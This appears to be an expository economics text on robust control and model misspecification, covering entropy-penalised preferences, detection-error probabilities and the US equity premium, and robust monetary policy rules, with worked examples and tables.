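The value $V$ is useful because it comes with a guarantee. Since $V$ is a minimum, the plan's expected utility under any model $p$ is at least $V - \theta R(p,q)$. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) derives this guarantee for a more general problem. If the true probability of the bad state is 60%, the relative entropy is 0.020 and the guarantee with θ = 1 is 0.360, while the plan's actual expected utility is 0.4. With θ = 0.5, the guarantee is lower at zero relative entropy, 0.283, but it falls half as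 fast as relative entropy rises, so it is higher for models whose relative entropy exceeds about 0.19.

The formula excludes models only when they give some probability to an event that the baseline rules out, because their relative entropy is infinite. This can be more restrictive than it sounds. In the continuous-time version in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), the opponent can change how income drifts but not its volatility. A saver who worried mainly about volatility would need a different kind of set.

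### A budget in place of a price

Under constraint preferences, the opponent may use any model whose relative entropy to the baseline is at most η, and pays nothing. The Lagrangian for this problem is

$$E_p[U] + \theta\big(R(p,q) - \eta\big).$$

Since $\theta\eta$ does not depend on $p$, the minimiser is the same exponentially tilted model as before. θ is now the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, which is the rate at which worst-case expected utility falls as the budget grows. In the two-state example, a budget of 0.111 corresponds to θ = 1, and both give the bad state a probability of 0.731. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* uses the same argument to show that, for a given consumption plan, the two kinds of saver would put the same prices on risky assets.

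But the two savers rank some plans differently. The constraint saver values the two-state plan at 0.269, while the multiplier saver, who adds an entropy penalty to expected utility, values it at 0.380. If both are offered a sure utility of 0.3 instead, the constraint saver accepts it and the multiplier saver keeps the risky plan.

Raising the stakes reverses this. Suppose the good state yields 10 instead of 1. With a budget of 0.111, the worst-case chance of the bad state is still 0.731, so the constraint saver values the plan at 2.69. But with a fixed multiplier of 1, the opponent gains much more from each distortion and pushes the chance of the bad state above 0.9999. The multiplier saver values the plan at only 0.69 and would exchange it for a sure utility of 1, but the constraint saver would not. A multiplier and a budget therefore match only for a particular plan, and someone who calibrates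 either one on small decisions could get very different behaviour on large ones.

The two savers also differ in what they must track over time. Suppose a saver allows a total relative entropy of 0.2 over two years, and the worst-case model uses 0.15 of it in the first. To stick to the original plan, the saver must guard in the second year against only the remaining 0.05, divided among the possible outcomes of the first year in whatever way hurts most. A saver who starts the second year with a fresh budget of 0.2 will be more cautious than planned and abandon the plan. Hansen and colleagues (2004) solve this by tracking the unused entropy, which they call continuation entropy. They show that the two games then lead to the same decisions. A multiplier saver doesn't need to track anything, because the penalty on entropy is the same every year.

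Enlarging the set, as Epstein and Schneider proposed for Ellsberg's bettor, is less attractive here. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that doing so can make the decision problem degenerate once the decision maker also fears misspecification. Applied economists tend to use the entropy penalty instead, mostly because it is mathematically convenient.

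### Axioms for the multiplier rule

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, worked out what a person's choices must look like for the multiplier formula to describe them. He started from a broad family called variational preferences, for which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had given axioms in 2006. A person in this family ranks plans by

$$\min_p \big\{E_p[U] + c(p)\big\},$$

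where $c(p)$ is the cost of using model $p$. If the cost is infinite for every model except the baseline, this is expected utility. If it is zero inside a set and infinite outside, it is maxmin, which includes constraint preferences. The multiplier rule sets $c(p) = \theta R(p,q)$.

The family needs a weaker axiom than Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. If someone prefers one act to another after each is mixed with the same constant act, they must still prefer it when the constant act changes, but their preference may reverse when the proportions of the mixture change. Adding the same sure utility to both acts therefore cannot reverse a preference, but changing the stakes can, as it did for the multiplier saver.

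Strzalecki proved that adding Savage's sure-thing principle and a technical continuity condition to the variational axioms leaves exactly the multiplier rule, provided at least three separate events matter to the person. This is surprising because Ellsberg's three-colour urn is the standard example of people violating that principle. A multiplier bettor whose baseline gives each colour a 1/3 chance would be indifferent between red and black if the opponent could tamper with all three colours. To get Ellsberg's pattern, we would have to stop the opponent from changing the chance of red.

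The rule does predict a preference for known odds when one urn is half red and half black and another has an unknown mixture. A multiplier bettor applies ordinary expected utility to the known urn and is more averse to uncertainty about the unknown one. With θ = 1, the bet on the unknown urn has a matching probability of 38% if winning has a utility of 1, and 7% if winning has a utility of 10. For a constraint bettor with a budget of 0.111, the matching probability is 27% in both cases, so an experimenter could distinguish the two bettors by varying the prize.

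An experimenter could also measure θ this way. Strzalecki suggests first asking what sure amount a person values as much as a $100 bet on the known urn, which reveals the curvature of their utility function. The sure amount they value as much as the same bet on the unknown urn then reveals θ. The method fails without known odds for comparison, because a multiplier bettor then makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with a more sharply curved utility function.

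### The breakdown point

In the two-state example, θ can be arbitrarily close to zero because no model can push expected utility below 0. The saver's losses, however, have no limit. If income has variance 1 and the opponent lowers its mean by a large $m$, the damage grows roughly as $m^2$ and the penalty as $\theta m^2/2$. When θ is below 2, the damage grows faster than the penalty, so the opponent always gains by choosing a larger $m$ and the problem has no finite value. For income of variance $\sigma^2$, this threshold is $2\sigma^2$, which economists call the breakdown point.

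As θ falls towards 2, the saver saves nearly all of this year's income. A constraint saver never reaches this point, because a finite entropy budget limits how much damage a wrong forecast can do.

The breakdown point gives a lower limit for θ but is a poor guide to how much distrust is reasonable. A saver with θ = 3 is safely above that limit, yet prepares for a mean income of zero next year, five standard deviations below the forecast.

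### The units of θ

Relative entropy depends only on probabilities, so θ must be in units of utility. Utility has no natural scale, so it is hard to say whether a given θ is large or small. If we multiply every utility by ten, we must also multiply θ by ten to describe the same person. Strzalecki's theorem therefore identifies θ only once we fix the scale.

Counting the saver's consumption in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands multiplies utility by 100. A θ of 6 becomes 600, and the breakdown point rises from 2 to 200. If θ were kept at 6 after the change of units, the problem would have no solution.

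Economists therefore can't simply take a θ from one study and use it in another. Hansen and Sargent say that θ is specific to its context and should depend on how much confidence one has in the data behind the model. An entropy budget avoids the problem of units, but it is no easier to choose by intuition.

### Distrust or patience?

Observing how much people save does not settle the matter either. The distrustful saver with θ = 6 minimises

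$$(5+s)^2 + 1.5\,(5-s)^2.$$

A saver who trusts the forecast completely but cares 1.5 times as much about next year as about this year would minimise the same expression. Both savers put aside $10,000, so a bank that saw only their accounts could not tell the distrustful one from the patient one.

Impatience can also hide a saver's distrust of the forecast. If the saver with θ = 6 applies a weight of only 2/3 to next year, including the opponent's penalty in that year, the effects of impatience and distrust on saving cancel. This saver puts aside nothing, like someone who trusts the forecast and weights both years equally.

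Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini proved that this happens in their full model too, as QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains. Let δ be the discount factor of a saver who trusts the baseline, and suppose the interest rate exactly compensates for discounting, so that δ times one plus the interest rate is 1. A distrustful saver follows the same consumption plan if their discount factor is

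$$\hat\delta = \delta\left(1 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{\theta(1-\delta)}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the change in consumption from one period to the next. In QuantEcon's example δ is 0.95 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0227. Every saver in the table below consumes the same amount in every period.

| Price θ | Discount factor | Growth per period of the shortfall from full satisfaction, in the worst-case model |
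|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.950 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.9% |
| 40 | 0.928 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.907 | 4.8% |
| 18.2 (breakdown point) | 0.9025 | 5.3% |

The breakdown point is much higher than in a one-period problem with the same variance, where it would be about 0.045. A lasting distortion does damage in every later period, so the opponent can do far more total damage for the same penalty.

In the table, the trusting saver expects the shortfall to stay the same on average, while the saver with θ = 20 plans for it to grow by nearly 5% every period. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* models an economy of such savers, who differ in both distrust and patience but save identically.

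Because of this equivalence, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini could not estimate θ from their data on quarterly US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. They instead estimated the model as if households trusted the forecast, with a quarterly discount factor of about 0.997, and then worked out which other pairs of θ and discount factor would fit the data equally well.

Economists used asset prices to choose among the pairs. People who consume alike can still value a risky asset differently, because each values it using a different worst-case model. Asset prices can show which θ fits the market, but not whether that much distrust is reasonable, so economists also look at the detection-error probability of the worst-case model.

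## Detection-error probability and the US equity premium

A statistician knows that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and has to decide which after watching some tosses. The best test picks whichever possibility makes the observed tosses more probable. After ten tosses, it is wrong 38% of the time if the coin is fair and 37% of the time if it is biased. The detection-error probability, $p$, is the average of these two error rates, about 0.37. A value of 0.5 would mean the test does no better than guessing. After a hundred tosses, $p$ falls to 0.16.

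Economists use $p$ to judge whether a θ or entropy budget is reasonable. A higher $p$ for the worst-case model and the baseline makes distrust of the baseline easier to defend. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) recommend this as a practical way to specify the sets in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. The best-known application of this method is to a puzzle about US share prices.

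### The puzzle

In the postwar data that QuantEcon uses, US shares returned an average of 2.27% a quarter and safe assets 0.32%. The gap between the two returns had a standard deviation of 7.67 percentage points. Shareholders therefore earned about 0.25 points of extra return for each point of volatility, a figure called the Sharpe ratio.

Investors should want some extra return on shares, because shares tend to do badly when people are already poorer. In the standard theory, the highest Sharpe ratio any asset can offer is roughly $\gamma\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of consumption growth and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For total US consumption, $\sigma$ is only 0.5% a quarter, so a Sharpe ratio of 0.25 requires a $\gamma$ of about 50.

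Someone with a $\gamma$ of 50 would give up nearly 19% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 20%, while someone with a $\gamma$ of 2 would give up 4%. The economist Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found a $\gamma$ of 50 or 100 in how people diversify their portfolios, choose insurance deductibles, take jobs with uncertain earnings or play state lotteries.

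In the simplest version of the theory, such a high $\gamma$ also makes people extremely reluctant to let consumption vary over time. Since consumption grows, they would want to borrow, and the safe interest rate would have to be about 25% per quarter to stop them. In 2000, Thomas Tallarini obtained a sensible interest rate by separating people's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption between dates, but his model still needs a $\gamma$ of about 50.

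### Risk aversion as doubt

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, kept Tallarini's equations but interpreted them differently. Their household has logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a modest $\gamma$ of 1, but doubts its model of consumption growth. If it has multiplier preferences, it ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's household does when

$$\theta = \frac{1}{(1-\delta)(\gamma-1)}.$$

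With a quarterly discount factor δ of 0.995, a $\gamma$ of 50 corresponds to a θ of about 4.1. Economists cannot use data on consumption and asset prices to tell the two households apart, much as they could not use savings accounts to tell the distrustful saver from the patient one.

The two interpretations do call for different ways of judging the number. If it measures risk aversion, it should be the same in any economy, and one can compare it with how people behave when they face gambles with known odds. If it measures doubt, one should ask how much the household could have learned from its data. Anderson and colleagues point out that θ should then change from one economy to another, because the same θ can imply a worst-case model that is hard to detect in one economy and easy to detect in another.

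### The procedure

In the baseline model, the logarithm of consumption follows a random walk, changing each quarter by $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is 0.495%, $\sigma$ is 0.5% and $\varepsilon$ is a normal shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The data contain $T = 235$ quarterly growth rates from 1948 to 2006.

1. Choose a value of θ.
2. Solve for the worst-case model.
3. Simulate many histories of $T$ quarters from the baseline, run a likelihood-ratio test on each, and count how often it picks the worst-case model.
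4. Simulate as many histories from the worst-case model and count how often the test picks the baseline.
5. Average the two error rates to get $p$.
6. If $p$ is too low, the household fears a model that the data would probably have exposed, so raise θ and start again. If $p$ is higher than necessary, lower θ.

In step 2, the exponential tilting of the previous section lowers the mean of the shock from 0 to some negative number $w$ and leaves its variance alone. A shock of one standard deviation changes log consumption by $\sigma$ for ever, which is worth $\sigma/(1-\delta)$ in discounted utility. The opponent shifts the mean by this amount divided by θ:

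$$w = -\frac{\sigma}{(1-\delta)\,\theta}.$$

With these numbers $\sigma/(1-\delta)$ happens to equal 1, so $w$ is simply $-1/\theta$.

The early studies used 100,000 or 500,000 simulations for each error rate, according to Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*. For this model, though, we can do steps 3 to 5 by hand. The log likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the baseline for a single shock is

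$$\ln\frac{e^{-(\varepsilon-w)^2/2}}{e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}} = w\varepsilon - \frac{w^2}{2}.$$

Over $T$ quarters these add up to $L = w\sum\varepsilon_t - Tw^2/2$. If the baseline is true, $L$ is normal with mean $-Tw^2/2$ and standard deviation $|w|\sqrt{T}$. The test makes a mistake when $L$ is positive, which requires $L$ to be at least $|w|\sqrt{T}/2$ standard deviations above its mean. If the worst-case model is true, the mean is $+Tw^2/2$ and the standard deviation is the same, so the other mistake is equally likely. Both error rates, and therefore their average, equal

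$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{|w|\sqrt{T}}{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Okubo proves that similar formulas hold whenever the household's value is linear in independent normal shocks, which covers several other popular models of consumption.

The formula also converts $p$ into relative entropy, which is $w^2/2$ for one quarter and $Tw^2/2$ for the whole sample. Choosing $p$ therefore determines the radius of the set of models. For $p = 0.10$, the radius over the whole sample is about 3.3.

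### Results at different values of p

For $p = 0.10$, $|w|\sqrt{T}/2$ must be 1.28, so $w$ is −0.167 and θ is 5.98. Described in terms of risk aversion, the same household would have a $\gamma$ of 34.

| Detection-error probability | Shift $w$ | Worst-case growth per year | Equivalent risk aversion | Highest possible Sharpe ratio | Extra consumption that would offset the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
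| 0.50 | 0 | 1.98% | 1 | 0.005 | 0% |
| 0.20 | −0.110 | 1.76% | 23 | 0.115 | 5.6% |
| 0.10 | −0.167 | 1.65% | 34 | 0.173 | 8.7% |
| 0.05 | −0.215 | 1.55% | 44 | 0.222 | 11.3% |
| 0.03 | −0.245 | 1.49% | 50 | 0.254 | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | −0.304 | 1.37% | 62 | 0.316 | 16.3% |

At $p = 0.10$, the household fears that growth is a third of a percentage point a year slower than its model predicts. Over 59 years, that would leave people about 18% poorer than the model predicts. Almost all of the Sharpe ratio in the table comes from this fear, since risk alone accounts for only 0.005.

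The last column shows how much more the household would have to consume in every period to compensate for its doubts. At $p = 0.10$ this is 8.7%, compared with only 0.25% to compensate for ordinary fluctuations in consumption. A household with constraint preferences and the same worst-case model would need about 18%, because its value leaves out the entropy penalty.

On the older interpretation, high share returns implied that people would pay a lot for a government to smooth out booms and recessions. Barillas and colleagues conclude that these returns instead reflect what people would pay to remove their doubts about long-run growth, which no stabilisation policy would do.

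The 8.7% does not measure conservatism, because the model takes total consumption as given and the household's doubts change only the prices at which it is willing to hold assets.

### Matching share prices takes a larger set

The observed Sharpe ratio is about 0.25. With a detection-error probability $p$ of 0.10, the model produces a ratio of 0.173, about two thirds of the observed value. Matching the observed ratio requires lowering $p$ to about 0.03. Okubo gets a $p$ of 0.0302 when $\gamma$ is 50, with a standard error of 0.005. Measured by relative entropy, the set of models needed to match the observed ratio has more than twice the radius of the set at $p = 0.10$.

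Barillas and colleagues therefore say that plausible values of $p$ give prices that "approach" the required level. Using three continuous-time models and a sample of 200 quarters, Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that reasonable doubts explain a substantial part of the equity premium but not all of it. They suggest that something else, such as market frictions or different preferences, would have to explain the rest.

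$p$ was supposed to be an independent check on whether the doubts needed to explain prices are believable. It can't be one if we call 0.03 reasonable because that value fits the prices.

The second model of consumption in these studies is trend-stationary, meaning that consumption keeps returning to a fixed growth path. A shock fades by about 2% a quarter, so it does about a fifth as much damage over a lifetime as a permanent one. Under the formulas in the QuantEcon lecture, this model needs a $\gamma$ of about 245 to match the Sharpe ratio of 0.25 in the data. The lecture's text puts the required $\gamma$ at about 75, but the formulas give a Sharpe ratio of only 0.08 at that value.

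The figure of 75 comes from the 2009 paper. Okubo could not corroborate it, and notes that Hansen and Sargent's 2008 book gives about 250 for nearly the same data. He therefore uses 250, for which $p$ is 0.028. The standard error is 0.049, so this estimate is very imprecise.

The correction widens the gap in risk aversion between the two models, to 50 against about 245, although both need a $p$ of about 0.03. QuantEcon calls the agreement in $p$ striking and treats it as evidence for doubt rather than risk aversion. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because in both models the same $w$ determines the Sharpe ratio and $p$. Any two models of this type would agree on $p$, even if households had no doubts. Hansen and colleagues found nearly the same relationship numerically in 2002, and Anderson and colleagues later explained it mathematically.

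Worst-case models with the same $p$ can also do different amounts of damage. With $p = 0.03$, the worst-case model lowers expected log consumption after 60 years by 0.29 if shocks are permanent (the random walk), but by only 0.06 if they fade (the trend-stationary model). Barillas and colleagues report virtually identical welfare losses from doubt in the two models, which holds if we compensate the household with a boost to its starting consumption that fades as shocks do. If the boost is permanent, QuantEcon's formulas give a loss of only 1.7% for the trend-stationary model at $p = 0.10$, against 8.7% for the random walk.

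### Why decades of data leave growth uncertain

In a random walk, average growth over the sample depends only on the first and last observations, so we would learn almost nothing more about it by recording consumption every week. Volatility is much easier to learn, because every additional observation shows how much consumption moves from one date to the next. Anderson and colleagues use this contrast to justify an opponent who changes growth but not volatility.

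Only more years of data will lower $p$ for the same pair of models. Reducing it from 0.10 to 0.01 would take 3.3 times as much data, or about 194 years in total. Anderson and colleagues argue that a household that discounts the future will not wait that long, so it treats the possible error as permanent.

A model of growth could also be wrong in less obvious ways than overstating growth by a constant amount. In one of the models in Anderson and colleagues, growth has a slow-moving component, so a shock takes about ten years to have most of its effect on consumption. In Hansen and Sargent (2010), a consumer who is unsure which model of growth is right, and fears that each is misspecified, becomes more pessimistic in bad times, so the extra return the consumer demands rises in recessions.

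Still, the statistical case for the worst-case model is weaker than $p = 0.10$ suggests. The standard error of average growth is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.13 percentage points a year. The worst-case growth rate is 2.6 standard errors below the estimate at $p = 0.10$ and 3.8 below at $p = 0.03$. It is within two standard errors only when $p$ is above about 0.16, and at $p = 0.05$ it is 3.3 away, although QuantEcon says it stays inside or very near the two-standard-error band for $p$ between 0.05 and 0.20.

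A model can be that far away and still have a 10% detection error because $p$ is an average over samples that might have occurred. The test's cutoff is halfway between the two models, only 1.28 standard errors from each, so a sample from either model has a 10% chance of crossing it. But the household has one actual sample, and its baseline is the growth rate that best fits that sample. The average shock is therefore zero, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the baseline is $e^{Tw^2/2}$. This ratio is about 4 to 1 for $p = 0.20$, 27 to 1 for $p = 0.10$, and nearly 1,200 to 1 for $p = 0.03$.

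This is a serious objection to using $p$ to measure what the data have failed to rule out. A defender could reply that the household worries about many kinds of error, including a change in growth after the sample ends, and that the constant shift only stands in for them. That may be so, but then the test on past data doesn't measure what the household fears.

### Chernoff bounds

For more complicated models there is no simple formula for $p$. Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound that the statistician Herman Chernoff introduced in 1952. With $L$ again the log likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the baseline, the average error is

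$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[\min(e^{L},\,1)\big],$$

where the expectation is under the baseline. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the smaller of $e^{L}$ and 1 is never more than $e^{\alpha L}$. Replacing one by the other gives

$$p \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[e^{\alpha L}\big].$$

With a constant shift in a normal shock, the best choice of $\alpha$ is 1/2, and the bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-Tw^2/8}$.

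The bound is convenient because one can calculate it even when the worst-case shift varies with the state of the economy. In the permanent-income model of Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, the shift varies only slightly. For an average shift of 0.12 and 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues compute a bound of 0.32, and their simulations give a $p$ of 0.185. The exact $p$ for a constant shift of the same size is 0.198, so the details of the model matter little in this range. They matter more for larger shifts. At 0.3, the simulated $p$ is 0.004 and the $p$ for a constant shift is 0.017.

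The bound is loose, at 0.22 for the random walk with $p = 0.10$. A researcher who set the bound to 0.10, mistaking it for $p$, would have a $p$ of 0.036 and would match about 95% of the observed Sharpe ratio. Because the bound is an upper limit on errors, it can prove that two models are easy to tell apart but not that they are hard to tell apart, which is what is needed here.

### A radius fixed in advance

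In the procedure above, one has to solve the household's problem before knowing how detectable its worst-case model is. The economists Anne Balter and Antoon Pelsser avoid this by choosing the radius first. They start from the chance $a$ of rejecting the baseline when it is true (a Type I error), the chance $b$ of keeping it when the alternative is true (a Type II error), and the horizon $T$ of the test. For a shift in the mean of a normal shock, the radius is

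$$k = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a) + \Phi^{-1}(1-b)}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term is how far the sample average must be from the baseline, in standard errors, before the test rejects the baseline. The second is how much further away the alternative must be for the test to detect it with probability $1-b$. The set contains every shift no larger than $k$.

If $a$ and $b$ both equal $p$, this is the earlier formula solved for $|w|$. With the common choices $a = 5\%$ and $b = 20\%$, the radius for 235 quarters is 0.162, almost the same as at $p = 0.10$. The main advantage is that the two mistakes can have different weights. A pension fund that would suffer badly from wrongly trusting its baseline could keep $a$ at 5% and lower $b$ to 5%, which raises the radius to 0.215.

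Being stricter about missed errors enlarges the set, because an alternative is excluded only when the test would be very likely to catch it, and fewer alternatives meet a stricter standard.

### Sets defined by calibration tests

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, uses tests of this kind to define a set without a baseline radius or a worst-case opponent penalized for entropy. The paper considers an automatic controller that chooses a plan using forecasts of things such as demand or the movements of others.

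Each test multiplies the forecast error by a chosen weight and checks whether the average is close to zero. Data from independent trials give a confidence interval for each average. The set contains every pattern of expected outcomes consistent with all the intervals, so more tests or more data can shrink it.

The important choice is how to weight forecast errors, because some have no effect on the expected utility of the chosen plan and others have a large effect. Preciado weights errors by how much they matter to the plan, and adds tests to cover changes in how often different situations arise. In a designed study with 240 situations, two added tests removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case bias in the plan's estimated value. Relative entropy instead measures how detectable an error is in the data, whether or not the error matters.

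The study used synthetic data, and its guarantees hold only if the probabilities of the outcomes in each situation stay the same. A generic correction that ignored the plan reduced costs by 3.2%, more than the 2.6% from the tailored one. Tailored tests would also do little for the household that doubts its growth model, because the feature that matters most to it is average growth, and a test of that would rely on the same 235 quarters of data.

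### What remains conventional

Economists often regard a $p$ of 10% to 20% as reasonable, but no theorem picks out that range. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, present detection-error probabilities as a way to discipline the amount of robustness, which is weaker than claiming that they determine it. Lowering $p$ from 20% to 10% raises the equivalent risk aversion from 23 to 34 and the cost of doubt from 5.6% to 8.7% of consumption. Choosing $p$ is less arbitrary than choosing θ directly, since people can at least understand what a 10% error rate is, but it is still a judgement.

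The sample length matters as much. With $p$ held at 0.10, a household that trusted only the last 27 years of data would fear a shift of −0.247, and the model would explain the whole Sharpe ratio. With 150 years of relevant data, the shift would be only −0.105 and the model would explain about 43% of the ratio. A household that doubts its model might also be unsure whether data from before a war or a major change in the economy are still relevant.

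The test also assumes a hypothetical statistician who knows both models exactly, considers them equally likely beforehand, regards both mistakes as equally bad and must choose after a fixed amount of data. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple. If the statistician instead starts out 90% confident in the baseline and minimises the overall chance of a mistake, that chance is only about 5% for the pair of models with $p = 0.10$, but the statistician misses the worst-case model a third of the time when it is true. One could therefore call the household's fear excessive by citing the overall error rate, or reasonable by citing how often the worst-case model is missed.

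Households do not run such tests. The argument is that even a competent statistician with all the data would struggle to rule out what they fear, so we should not assume that they have ruled it out. $p$ therefore limits how much doubt we may attribute to people, but it is not evidence that they have that much.

### Calibrating from prices or surveys

To find out how much doubt people have, economists can look at prices or ask people directly. With prices, they find the θ that reproduces the observed Sharpe ratio (here θ is about 4.1), then compute $p$ to check whether that θ is believable. Djeutem and Kasa (2012) describe a study of stock-market volatility by Lewis and Whiteman that also uses detection-error probabilities to check an explanation based on doubt. But this method attributes to doubt everything the rest of the model fails to explain. If trading costs account for part of the equity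 premium, the estimated θ will be too low and the set too large.

One could size the set without a theory of share prices by surveying professional forecasters about long-run growth and letting the set run from the lowest forecast to the highest. If the lowest were half a percentage point a year below the baseline, $w$ would be −0.25 and $p$ just under 3%, so a rule that requires a $p$ of at least 10% would exclude a forecast that a professional actually holds. The set could also be far too small, because forecasters who use similar models and data may agree closely and all be wrong. Their disagreement is evidence about ambiguity between known models, but provides little evidence about misspecification that they share.

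Households' own growth forecasts could also reveal their doubt about the statistical baseline, but only if people report their worst-case model. If they did, and forecast 1.65% a year against a baseline of 1.98%, the gap would match $p = 0.10$. But the saver in the previous section planned for an income of $30,000 while still expecting $50,000. A household like that would report the baseline as its forecast even if it distrusted it.

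## Robust monetary policy and what the set leaves out

In the equity-premium model, the household's doubts change only the price of shares. A central bank that doubts its model has to decide whether to raise interest rates by more or less than it would if it trusted the model. Economists have reached both answers, depending on which models they include in the set.

### Brainard's smaller response

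In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a central bank that is unsure how strongly its policy works. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), restates the problem in one equation. Let $y$ be how far inflation will be above target if the bank does nothing, $x$ the rise in interest rates and $a$ the amount by which each point of that rise lowers inflation. The bank minimises the expected value of $(y - ax)^2$. If it knows that $a$ has mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, its best choice is

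$$x = \frac{\bar a}{\bar a^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,y.$$

Suppose inflation is heading for 2 points above target and $\bar a$ is 1. A bank that is certain of $a$ raises rates by 2 points. If the standard deviation of $a$ is 0.5, the bank raises them by 1.6. The smaller rise leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average, but the expected squared miss is 0.8 instead of 1, because a bigger move magnifies any error in $a$. Economists call this smaller response attenuation. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, summed it up as working out the best move and then doing less.

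Brainard's bank has a probability distribution for $a$. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) gives the bank only a range and has it minimise the worst-case loss. The bank then divides $y$ by the midpoint of the range, or does nothing if the range includes negative values. The table applies this to the same example and adds a bank that is uncertain about $y$ instead of $a$.

| What the bank doubts | Range | Rise in interest rates | Worst-case squared miss |
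|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2 | 0 |
| Where inflation is heading ($y$) | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The effect of policy ($a$) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| The effect of policy ($a$) | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| The effect of policy ($a$) | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0 | 4 |

Barlevy uses this model to show that a worst-case rule can respond as weakly as Brainard's. But if the range for $a$ is symmetric around 1, widening it doesn't change the bank's response until the lower end passes zero, and then the bank stops acting altogether.

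### Why some robust rules were aggressive

Barlevy lists five studies from 1999 to 2002 in which a central bank that guarded against the worst case responded more strongly to news than one that trusted its model. Some economists took this to be a general feature of robustness. Barlevy argues that the stronger response came from the models in those studies.

A small change to the example shows how it can happen. Suppose inflation is now 2 points above target, a fraction $c$ of it will carry over to next year, and moving interest rates is itself costly, so that the bank minimises

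$$(2c - x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

If $c$ is 1, the bank raises rates by 1.33 points and accepts the remaining inflation. If $c$ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, the worst case is 1.3, because the bank was already leaving inflation too high, so it raises rates by 1.73 points. A bank that instead averaged over a distribution for $c$ with mean 1 would still raise rates by 1.33 points.

This bank worries that inflation will persist, much as the saver's imagined opponent made bad luck persist. That worry leads it to respond more strongly to inflation, whereas a bank that is unsure of its policy's effect should usually respond less. A real central bank is uncertain about both, so it needs a way to decide how much of each kind of uncertainty to allow for.

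### Estimating the set from the model's errors

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, tried to settle this with data. Their baseline is a small model of the US economy by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson. It has one equation for inflation and another for the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. The central bank follows a simple rule that sets the interest rate in proportion to inflation and the output gap. John Taylor's 1993 rule, the best known of this kind, uses coefficients of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap.

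Onatski and Williams first show what can go wrong without such data. They let the baseline's forecast errors follow any pattern within a limit on their total size, then let that limit grow without bound. This gives an "extremely robust" rule with coefficients of 3.10 and 1.41. When they re-estimate the model with a few extra lags and vary the model's coefficients, this rule makes the economy unstable for a set of coefficients inside the 20% confidence region, a very small departure from the estimates. A version of Taylor's rule keeps the economy stable throughout the 60% region.

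The extremely robust rule was designed for unlimited errors, but it fails easily because the original set treats errors as shocks that arrive from outside, whatever the bank does. An error in the estimated effect of interest rates does more damage the more the bank moves rates, and this rule moves them a lot.

To build a better set, Onatski and Williams used a technique from engineering called model error modelling:

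1. Collect the baseline's past forecast errors, along with the errors in the figures that policymakers had at the time, which statisticians later revised.
2. Fit a second model to those errors, letting them depend on past inflation, output, interest rates and earlier errors.
3. Simulate thousands of versions of the second model that are consistent with the data. A Bayesian bank can minimise its average loss over these versions.
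4. For a worst-case bank, split each of the eleven relationships in the second model into slow and fast movements. At each speed, draw a circle around the best estimate that is just large enough to hold half of the simulated versions. The set contains every model that stays inside all the circles.

The results depended heavily on what the bank believed before it saw the data.

| How the bank treats its doubts | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Loss |
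|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the baseline | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| Average, data only | 1.52 | 0.25 | 35.7 |
| Average, data and prior beliefs | 2.73 | 1.18 | 29.6 |
| Worst case, data only | No rule is safe | No rule is safe | Unlimited |
| Worst case, data and prior beliefs | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |
| Worst case, prior beliefs, business-cycle movements only | 1.50 | 0.50 | 27.9 |

(The loss is an average for the Bayesian banks and a maximum for the worst-case banks, so the two are not comparable.)

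When Onatski and Williams used the data alone, the set was so large that every rule they tried led to instability in the worst case. They therefore added prior beliefs, chosen so that about 90% of the models drawn from them would be stable under Taylor's rule. This assumption is reasonable, since the US economy had not spiralled out of control under roughly similar policies. But the size of the set that produced a usable answer then depended partly on a judgement about Taylor's rule, not only on the errors.

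Two other choices affect the size of the set. The first is the 50% cutoff, which Onatski and Williams say is arbitrary. The second is that they sized the circles one at a time, so the imagined opponent can go to the edge of all eleven at once, even if the data suggest that such errors rarely occur together. The worst-case model ended up far outside the band that held half of the Bayesian bank's models.

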